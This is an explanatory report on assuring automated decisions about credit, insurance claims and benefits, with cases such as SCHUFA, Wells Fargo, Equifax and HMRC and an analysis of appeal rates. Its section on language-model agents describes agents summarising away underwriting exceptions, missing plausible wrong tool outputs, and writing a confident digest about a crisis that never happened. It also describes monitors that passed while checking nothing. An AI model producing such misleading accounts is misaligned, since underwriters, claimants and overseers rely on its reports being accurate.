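# Assurance of AI systems that decide on credit, insurance claims and benefits: silent failure, reversibility and control at the point of execution

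## How automated systems decide on credit, claims and benefits

Lenders, insurers, clinics and public agencies use automated systems to make or largely determine decisions about people: whether a bank lends to an applicant, what a driver pays for cover, whether an insurer pays a claim, which patient a clinic sees first, and whether a household qualifies for support. The operator is the organisation that uses such a system and answers for its decisions. The affected person is the applicant, borrower, policyholder, patient or claimant. Lenders were already scoring applicants with statistical formulas in the 1950s. Newer systems can also read the file, draft the recommendation and start the payment.

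An automated decision on credit, claims or benefits can be a wrong refusal or a wrong grant. A wrong refusal denies, cuts or terminates something the person was entitled to or qualified for. A wrong grant approves or pays something that the rules or the facts did not support. Decisions on benefits and insurance claims can be checked against the statute or policy wording that sets out what the operator owes. Credit decisions are harder to check because nobody is entitled to a loan, and "qualified" may mean either that the applicant met the lender's criteria or that the applicant would have repaid.

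Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%, and 100 applicants each have an estimated chance of 6%. If the estimate is right, about 94 of them would have repaid. All 100 refusals are correct under the lender's criteria, but about 94 are errors if an error means refusing someone who would have repaid. People use "error" in both senses, so disputes about error rates in lending are sometimes only about which sense is meant.

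### Five uses

| Use | What the operator decides | A wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether to lend, open an account or offer cover | A lender turns down an applicant whose credit file contains another person's debt |
| Pricing | The interest rate or premium | A careful driver pays the premium of a much riskier one |
| Claims | Whether to pay, and how much | An insurer denies a treatment that the policy covers |
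| Triage | Who goes first, and which cases get a closer look | An urgent patient waits behind people who could have waited |
| Eligibility | Whether a person qualifies for public support, and for how much | An agency stops a disability payment to someone who still meets the rules |

Errors in pricing and triage are harder to classify as wrong refusals or wrong grants than errors in the other uses. An overcharged driver is still offered a policy, and a patient put in the wrong place in the queue still gets seen. But either error can amount to a refusal if the driver cannot afford the premium or the patient gives up waiting.

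### One claim and one loan application

Most of these decisions pass through the same steps. The operator gathers data, a model produces a score or prediction, and a rule or threshold turns that into a recommendation. A person or a system then executes the action, the operator sends a notice, and the affected person may appeal.

When a homeowner's kitchen floods, a contractor may photograph and measure the damage. *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) describes Encircle, a claims app that uses AI to turn this data into a full scope of repair work and passes it to Xactimate, a program that prices repairs. Encircle produces roughly 1,000 scopes a day. One of its developers told Jergler that contractors' data is now "90% more accurate", but this is the vendor's own figure and is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as accurate before. The policyholder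 sees little of this stage. In surveys by the research firm J.D. Power, some customers felt their insurer never used, or never looked at, the photos they had submitted.

The system then applies a rule. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), a claims system is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, so it approves a claim estimated at $4,800. A revised estimate of $7,200 arrives after the approval but before the payment, and a claim of that size needs a senior reviewer. Relying on the earlier approval to make the payment would now be improper, even though the approval was proper when the system gave it.

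The point of execution is the moment a decision takes effect outside the system. For the flooded kitchen claim, it is the transfer of the money. For a new insurance policy, it is when the insurer binds the policy, committing itself to the cover. A refusal takes effect when the insurer issues it, so the same letter can both execute the decision and notify the homeowner. The homeowner can then ask the insurer to review the decision and, depending on the country, go on to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

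*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a refused loan. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA gathers data on consumers and computes a score for how likely each is to meet payment commitments. It gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA held the data and produced the score, while the lender applied the threshold and issued the refusal.

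That split made the refusal hard to contest. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its contractual partners made the decisions. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred it to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

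Customers Bank in Pennsylvania closed commercial loans in seven days during an AI pilot, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). The bank says this usually takes 30 to 60 days.

### Rules, scores and agents

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. A benefits program that refuses anyone with income above a limit always gives the same result for the same input, and an official can read the rule to see why a claimant was refused. If the outcome is wrong, the fault lies in the rule, the code that applies it, or the data.

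Statistical scores came next. A model learns from past cases how certain characteristics went together with an outcome such as default, then estimates the probability of that outcome for a new person. The CJEU described SCHUFA's scores as assuming that a person's behaviour can be predicted from that of a group with comparable characteristics. A score therefore describes a group but is applied to one member of it, and it leads to a decision only once an operator sets a threshold. More can go wrong than with a fixed rule, because the past cases may not resemble the present ones and nobody can find the mistake by reading a line of code.

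The newest systems are language-model agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can read documents, plan a series of steps and call other programs, including payment and policy systems. Agents can make a kind of error that the older systems did not. In another invented case from Bhadane and colleagues, a program extracts three separate exceptions to an insurer's guidelines from an application for commercial property cover. The agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends binding the policy, and a junior underwriter relies on the summary and approves it. A check on amounts would not catch this error, because every figure in the file is correct and the fault is in the wording of the summary.

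Operators combine the three. An agent handling a loan file may fetch a statistical score and apply a fixed limit to it in one run.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

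A wider survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covered 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. It put adoption of agents at 52%, counting the 29% still piloting them and the 23% further along. It also found that 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, a category that includes statistical models as well as agents.

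Insurers in the EU looked more cautious. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, received survey responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that only 84 of the 957 uses insurers listed involved agents, 49 of them customer-facing and 35 in the back office. Insurers expected wider use in claims and underwriting in three to five years. These answers are already old, since EIOPA (2025) had set a deadline of 15 July 2025. Since then, the American insurer Allstate has announced a personal assistant agent for customers, which its chief executive said in November 2026 would arrive early in 2027, according to Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026). The agent is meant to handle customers'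 transactions and give them context on their coverage needs, which falls short of deciding claims.

The 80% and 52% figures probably differ partly because of who answered and partly because of what they called an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that, without a clear definition, claims of AI adoption at banks deserve some scepticism. The 9% figure is more useful here because it concerns the activities in which a person gains or loses something. But it counts firms, not decisions, and one large lender can make more decisions in a week than a small one makes in years. None of these surveys covers the agencies that pay benefits.

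### When a score counts as a decision

A system is advisory if a person with authority to override its output weighs it against other information and sometimes does override it. If the output settles the matter regardless of who signs, the system is making the decision. The difference matters legally, and operators and their suppliers often have reason to call a system advisory. SCHUFA did so when it told OQ that the lenders made the decisions. There is a similar dispute over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

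The SCHUFA case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Nobody seriously disputed that software alone produced the scores. It was much less clear whether a score was a "decision" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

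The Court first read the word "decision" broadly, as covering many kinds of act that may affect a person. It then looked at how banks used the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused consumers with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". A score that plays a determining role in the granting of credit is therefore itself an automated decision.

The Court also argued that the opposite reading would leave a gap in OQ's right to an explanation. If producing the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have made a decision and so would not have to explain the logic behind the score to her. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it does not have the information.

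The CJEU read Article 22 as prohibiting such scores in principle, which is stricter than a duty to explain them. A credit agency may produce one only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person gives explicit consent. The safeguards include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision.

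How far the ruling reaches is less settled. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden judges' finding that refusals were near-automatic and did not measure them. It also set no percentage at which a lender begins to "draw strongly" on a score, so a bank that refuses, say, 60% of low scorers could fairly argue that it only treats the score as advice. The judgment did not end OQ's case, which, the law firm Michalsons notes, went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts about that exemption because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The judgment is not binding outside the EU, but anyone can use its method of judging whether a system decides by looking at what happens to people after its output arrives.

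### What assurance means

When a system makes decisions, or comes close to making them, its operator needs grounds for saying that it works. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, based on evidence that others can inspect. The claim has to be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "no payment of $5,000 or more is made without a senior approval that matches the current estimate", rather than "our claims system is safe".

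Testing means running a system on chosen cases and recording what it does. The results provide evidence for a claim but do not show that the evidence is sufficient. An audit examines records and controls against a set standard, usually for a fixed period and usually by someone independent. Legal compliance means meeting the duties that a law such as the EU AI Act or Colorado's AI statute places on the operator. An operator can meet all of these duties and still make errors that the law does not cover.

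Engineers also use "assurance" more narrowly. Bhadane and colleagues use "runtime assurance" to mean checking each consequential action against the current state of the case before the action takes effect. Such a check can be one source of assurance in the broader sense if someone can show that it works. A written policy is a weaker source. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the British survey in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

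## What makes a failure silent

Monitoring reveals a fault only if the fault changes something the operator measures. A silent failure is a run of wrong outcomes that the operator cannot distinguish from correct operation using the signals it routinely receives, such as error logs, approval rates, loss figures, complaint counts and scheduled audits.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 2,000 decisions a day and refuses 20% of claims. After a software update, its system starts to read some claimants' monthly wages as weekly wages, so their income looks more than four times as high as it is. The agency wrongly refuses ten of these people a day. Its letters still go out on time and cite a real rule, and its refusal rate rises only from 20% to 20.5%, so nobody watching those figures would suspect a fault.

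The definition requires a run of wrong outcomes because every operator makes isolated mistakes that no routine signal would pick up. It also makes silence depend on what the operator monitors. The wage fault would not be silent at an agency that compared its income figures with tax records every night. Engineers who run cloud services call this kind of gap in monitoring "differential observability". *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) explains that users of a service suffer while the monitor that should detect the problem still reports the service as healthy.

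### Who can see the fault

The definition focuses on the operator because the operator can stop the system, but other people may see the fault sooner. A claimant whose letter states her income will spot the wrong figure and may complain, though the agency will probably log one complaint among hundreds. If the letter says only "income above the limit", she may conclude that the rules are strict. An auditor will find the fault by recalculating incomes from payslips, but not by testing whether officials followed the software's output, because they always did.

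Some failures produce no letter. Between July 2013 and September 2018, the American bank Wells Fargo failed to offer a form of mortgage relief to about 190 borrowers because it had wrongly identified them as dead. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, describes the case in its *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the bank. Borrowers did not have to apply for this relief, so those affected received no refusal that they could question.

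Detection delay is the time between the first wrong outcome and when the operator recognises the fault. The people affected usually find out later, because the operator still has to identify them and tell them.

### Outages, drift and bad policies

*Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, contrasts a crashed server with a machine-learning model that keeps returning answers after it has started to get them wrong. An outage can hurt claimants just as badly, but staff soon notice it because the system stops.

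Model drift can cause silent failure. As the world changes, the patterns a model learned stop holding and its predictions get worse. The operator may not notice unless it compares predictions with outcomes. Many silent failures, including the wage fault above, involve no drift.

A model is opaque if nobody can readily follow how it reaches its answers. Its answers may still be right, and its operator can find errors by checking outcomes. The wage fault, by contrast, is in code that any programmer could read.

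Sometimes the system does what the operator wants and the policy itself is bad. From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it believed that a deposit was fraudulent. It relied largely on an automated filter to identify suspect deposits. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average, and the CFPB found the practice unfair. Freezing every account was the bank's normal practice, so the problem was not a lack of monitoring. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated benefit debts from averaged annual income, was also largely a bad policy applied as designed.

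An operator may also know that outcomes are wrong and hide this from the people affected. This is concealment, and monitoring does not fix it. Concealment can be hard to distinguish from silent failure when the operator knows about a defect but misjudges its effects.

### A formula at Wells Fargo

A loan modification changes the terms of a mortgage so that a borrower in difficulty can keep paying. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to work out who qualified, but the tool overstated the attorneys' fees that come with foreclosure, so some borrowers who should have qualified did not. Reints (2018), in *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures*, reported that by the bank's own count it wrongly refused 870 customers between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018, and about 545 of them lost their homes.

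That is one wrong refusal every three or four days, too few to show in the overall refusal rate of one of the largest banks in the country. Even once the bank started looking, it took time to find everyone affected. In August 2018 it put the number at 625. A wider review then found a related error in the same tool, according to WFAE's *Miscalculation By Wells Fargo Costs Customers Their Homes*. The bank had corrected one error in October 2015, but the other continued until April 2018. By 2022 the CFPB counted about 3,200 accounts with incorrect outcomes, a category that may be broader than the refusals the bank had counted.

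The CFPB announced in December 2022 that Wells Fargo had known of the problem for years before dealing with it. According to its order, the bank learned of the miscalculated fees in late 2013, reviewed the issue and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chance of a modification. The bank tried to correct the formula, but in March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers. It settled without admitting or denying these findings.

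Until late 2013, the failure was fully silent. For about the next four years, the bank knew that the formula was wrong but believed that nobody had lost a modification because of it. I would still call that a silent failure, but it was much less excusable because the bank could have exposed the harm by recalculating the refused applications with the correct fees. Concealment, strictly defined, means knowing that customers have suffered wrong outcomes and withholding it. The CFPB's findings indicate that this could not have begun before March 2018, and the bank disclosed the error publicly that August. This conclusion would change if someone at the bank had doubted the 2013 review at the time, but the findings don't show whether anyone did.

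The detection delay in this case also depends on the endpoint used. It was under four years if measured until somebody noticed a defect, but eight years if measured until the operator recognised that outcomes were wrong. The longer figure is the useful one because people kept losing their homes after 2013.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit reporting agencies, changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Many credit scores depend on how long ago events such as late card payments happened. After the change, some calculations of elapsed time used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was in the past, a late payment would have looked more recent than it was, which would have lowered the score.

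The CFPB (2025) found that "test code" had gone into Equifax's live system. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB says the error ended on 8 April, while Equifax says it ended on 6 April.

All of these scores fell within the normal range. A lender that received 668 instead of the correct 690 had no reason to doubt it, and a borrower who was offered a more expensive loan saw no sign of a mistake. Borrowers could not have found the error by checking their credit reports, the usual advice to worried borrowers, because it affected the scores but not the underlying reports.

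The lenders were the operators, because they used the scores Equifax sold them to make decisions. The fault at Equifax lasted three weeks. BestCards' *Equifax Provided Inaccurate Credit Scores* reports that Equifax began informing lenders in May, so they went at least six weeks without knowing. A trade publication reported the error that month and Equifax acknowledged it later, as Bienasz recounts. Some borrowers may never have learned that their scores were wrong.

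The extent of the harm is disputed. Equifax initially estimated that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision, while the CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both can be right, because a count of changed decisions leaves out people who were still approved for a loan but at a higher rate.

### Travel records and child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many do not report the move. HMRC therefore had the Home Office match claimants against airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong.

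The data recorded intended journeys, including some that never took place. One family ended up in the scheme after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home via Dublin and the land border could look as if they had never returned.

HMRC knew about such gaps. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, and this removed 12% of the matches. Before the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The travel data also went from covering 12 months to covering five years. HMRC had not planned this change, and did not notice it at first because the proportion of claimants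 matched was about the same as in the pilot.

The signals HMRC did watch were slow or easy to explain away. It tracked how many claims turned out to be valid, but claimants had a month to send their evidence and staff then had to read it. Calls from claimants rose, but HMRC had expected that as it opened more cases. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, about ten weeks after the rollout began.

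The wrong outcomes continued after the problem was recognised. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening them until the end of the month. In total, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and later confirmed that 59% of them, about 14,000 families, were eligible.

Not all of those suspensions count as silent failure. In the pilot, HMRC had found 61% of the people it investigated to be ineligible, so it knew that up to 39% of those whose payments it stopped might be entitled to them. It still suspended payments before asking questions, so errors at that rate were a known risk of its policy. At the pilot's rate, about 9,300 of the 23,794 suspensions would have been wrong. The rollout added roughly 4,800 more, though the National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the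 difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone.

People also disagree about whether this was an AI failure. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, treats the matching as an AI system. HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend and that it used no automated decision-making. But those staff no longer had the payroll check, the best way to spot a bad match. HMRC restored the check when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, and has since told Parliament that the scheme has returned to normal operation under tighter controls.

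Neither the Equifax error nor this one came from a model that had learned the wrong thing. Vardhan (2026) argues in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* that most failures arise in the data feeds, routing and infrastructure around a model. He gives no count to support "most", but both cases fit his argument.

### A triage score with the wrong target

A model can also learn exactly what its designers asked for and still produce wrong outcomes. American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many have used commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) drew on a large hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 to examine one widely used product.

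The software used the likely cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to treatment. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients at the threshold for automatic referral to the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those referred from 17.7% to 46.5%.

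The software predicted costs well for both groups, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Patients the software passed over received no notice. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare the scores with medical records, which gave them a measure of health that did not depend on spending.

The developer reproduced the result on about 3.7 million patients. It and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined cost with health, which cut the measured bias by 84%. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company.

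The rankings were wrong because the program was meant for the patients with the greatest need. If a hospital had bought the software only to reduce spending, the same rankings would have correctly applied its policy. An operator cannot tell these two situations apart unless it has stated what a right outcome is.

### Why wrong refusals make less noise

Wrong grants usually cost the operator money, and operators count money carefully. Wrong refusals and overcharges tend to save money or bring it in.

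| Use | After a wrong grant or too low a price | After a wrong refusal or too high a price |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The borrower defaults and the lender books a loss | The applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without |
| Insurance pricing | Claims exceed premiums | The driver pays too much or leaves |
| Insurance claims | The payment appears in claims costs | Claims costs fall |
| Benefits | The agency overpays, and an audit may find it | Spending falls |

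Even a lender with an incentive to find its mistaken refusals has no evidence of them, because it observes repayment only for the loans it made. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Hidden Tails* gives a sense of its scale.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records from the online lender LendingClub for 2012. Of the 53,367 loans, borrowers defaulted on 8,644, or 16%. LendingClub rejected another 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. Every borrower had a recorded credit score of 660 or more, so there is no repayment record for lower scores.

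Lenders can mistake this gap for evidence that their refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, acknowledges that a model trained only on approved applicants is biased. It then applies such a model to the rejected applicants, finds that all of them score as medium or high risk, and takes this as a sign that the refusals were sound. But because the model learned only from businesses that the old rules approved, its agreement with those rules is weak evidence of how the rejected businesses would have done.

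There are exceptions in both directions. Wrong grants of Child Benefit can go unnoticed for years because HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Wrong refusals can come to light quickly if they stop a payment that people already rely on, which is largely why HMRC heard about its error within weeks. Errors are hardest to notice when the person has nothing to compare the outcome with, such as on a first application or when quoted a price. Appeals reveal only some of these errors.

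### What a delay costs

The number of wrong outcomes is the number of decisions a day, times the share the fault affects, times the number of days the fault goes undetected. For the agency with the wage fault, that is 2,000 × 0.005 × 180 = 1,800 wrong refusals in about six months. If the agency then takes another two weeks to stop the fault, 140 more people are wrongly refused.

Ten extra refusals a day are hard to notice. The agency normally refuses about 400 claims a day, and if claims are independent, chance alone moves that number up or down by about 18 on a typical day. The extra ten would stand out in a monthly average, but only if the mix of claimants stayed the same. A seasonal rise in applications from people with higher earnings could easily hide them.

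Checking individual decisions works better. Suppose staff recalculate a random sample of decisions from scratch and always recognise the fault when it appears. They need to check about 600 decisions for a 95% chance of finding it. At 20 a day that takes 30 days, by which time the agency has wrongly refused 300 people. If they sample only refusals, where the fault is concentrated, they need about 120, which takes about six days, and the agency wrongly refuses about 60 people in that time. Sampling only refusals would miss a fault that caused the system to wrongly approve applications.

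### When operators share a vendor

Comparing operators can expose a fault that none of them would find alone. A borrower whom one bank refuses and three others accept has some reason to question the refusal, and a supervisor can ask why one insurer's denials differ from the rest. Both signals weaken if the operators buy the same score. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse about one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same model and threshold, all three refuse one in 20. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the general point that "try another place" protects people much less when errors are correlated.

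US mortgage lending is already concentrated in this way. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) finds that, in six states in 2021, two systems run by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handled 90% of the applications evaluated by automated underwriting. Just over half of the lenders using these systems sent more than 90% of their decisions through a single one. These figures measure dependence on a supplier and do not show that any shared error occurred.

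The best direct evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The study does not establish how many of those rejections were mistaken.

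Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of excluding people. Even if they are right about the number of people excluded, operators that share a fault lose the disagreement between them that might have exposed it. But the vendor can also correct a shared fault for every customer with one repair, as Equifax did for new scores.

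An operator might instead ask a second AI model to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent different models' errors are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

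Newer results also show that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Exam questions and graded essays are quite different from claims files, but an operator should not treat agreement between two models as proof that a decision is right.

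### What language-model agents change

Agents introduce new sources of silent failure because they act on whatever other programs return to them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools agents used for tasks such as trading and booking travel. Some faults produced an explicit error message, while others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. An error of that size could turn a $6,000 repair estimate into $4,000.

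The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had planted no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Telling an agent to check each result made no measurable difference. The six models were smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

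An agent can also turn an error into a convincing story. Wu documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. In one, an error page got into the material the system was meant to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had not happened and sent it to the user as a routine digest. An underwriter reading an agent's summary of a loan file could face the same problem, since a reader cannot tell from fluent text that the source was broken.

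The failures in Wu's system stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests caught almost none. This is one person's system, and Wu classified the failures with help from an AI model and no independent reviewer, so the percentages may not carry over to a bank or an agency. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a compatible pattern. In every case it examined, the failing component reported that it was working.

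Monitors can fail in the same way. Wu found that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months and passing every time. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

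## Why appeals do not reveal how many refusals are wrong

Appeals do not reveal how many refusals are wrong, because most people who are refused do not appeal. Operators and their critics often use appeals to judge this anyway, since an appeal makes somebody look at a refusal again. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed refusals that the operator or an outside reviewer reverses wholly or partly. A high overturn rate is a good reason to worry, but it covers only the refusals that people appealed.

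### Requests for nursing care

Medicare is the US health programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. More than half of the people in Medicare are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspectorate of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers how 19 insurers handled requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were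 appealed.

Half of the requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. It refused 14%, compared with 11% where insurers processed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and overturned its refusal in 99.7% of them. For the overall rate to reach 95%, the other insurers must have overturned about 92% of theirs, so UnitedHealth is not much of an outlier, although Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to it.

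The study measures refusals but does not isolate the effect of AI. naviHealth's higher refusal rate could come from its software, its staff or the kind of patients whose requests it handles. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but a takeover can also change staff and procedures.

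### The range that appeals leave open

Patients appealed 18 of every 100 nursing-facility refusals and won about 17 of those appeals (0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171). If we assume for now that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, at least 17 of the 100 were wrong. Nobody knows how many of the 82 unchallenged refusals were also wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 17%, if none were, to 99%, if all were.

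More generally, the error rate among refusals is *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*) × *u*, where *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *o* is the overturn rate and *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. Appeals data show *a* and *o* but not *u*. If unappealed refusals are wrong half as often as appealed ones, *u* is 47.5% and the error rate is about 56%.

The same calculation can be done for other types of care. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, gives the appeal rates for both in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026)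 counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals across all services that year.

| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest error rate | If unappealed refusals are wrong half as often | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 56% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 28% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 24% | 77% |
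| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 45% | 98% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities, the 95% that made the headlines, is more than twice the rate for the other two kinds of facility, but the lowest possible error rates are close together. The order reverses when overturned refusals are measured as a share of all requests. Of every 100 requests for long-term care hospitals, insurers refused 65 and later overturned about eight of those refusals. For rehabilitation, they refused 54 and overturned about seven. For nursing facilities, they overturned two.

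For a single insurer, the range of possible error rates can be so wide that it is almost useless. Patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals in 2024, and Kaiser overturned 51% of those. Anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of its refusals could have been wrong.

Unappealed refusals may be wrong more or less often than appealed ones. Appealing takes effort, and a doctor is more likely to do it for a patient with a strong case. But the patients who most need the care may be too ill to appeal, and some will accept the refusal because they assume the insurer knows the rules.

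### Gaps in the 2025 figures

From 2026, US rules require more insurers to publish their refusal and overturn rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first figures, which cover 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed.

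The 67% figure cannot be used to calculate a range for how many refusals are wrong, because the insurers do not have to report how many refusals people appealed. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change either. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Suppose two insurers have equal enrolment. One receives 900 appeals and overturns 90%, while the other receives 100 and overturns 40%. Together they overturned 85% of appeals, but weighting their rates by enrolment gives 65%.

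In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that it expects them to include the underlying counts, but it still does not require this. A proposed rule would make the counts compulsory but would not require insurers to break them down by type of service, so an average could still hide a figure of 95% for nursing facilities.

### What an overturned refusal proves

The ranges above rest on the assumption that overturned refusals were wrong. Insurers dispute this. Their trade association, AHIP, told Healthcare Dive that many refusals come from paperwork problems, such as doctors submitting incorrect information. If a doctor leaves out a test result and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to approve the appeal. The refusal was still wrong from the patient's side, because she was entitled to the care all along, but the insurer could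 not have prevented it by fixing its software.

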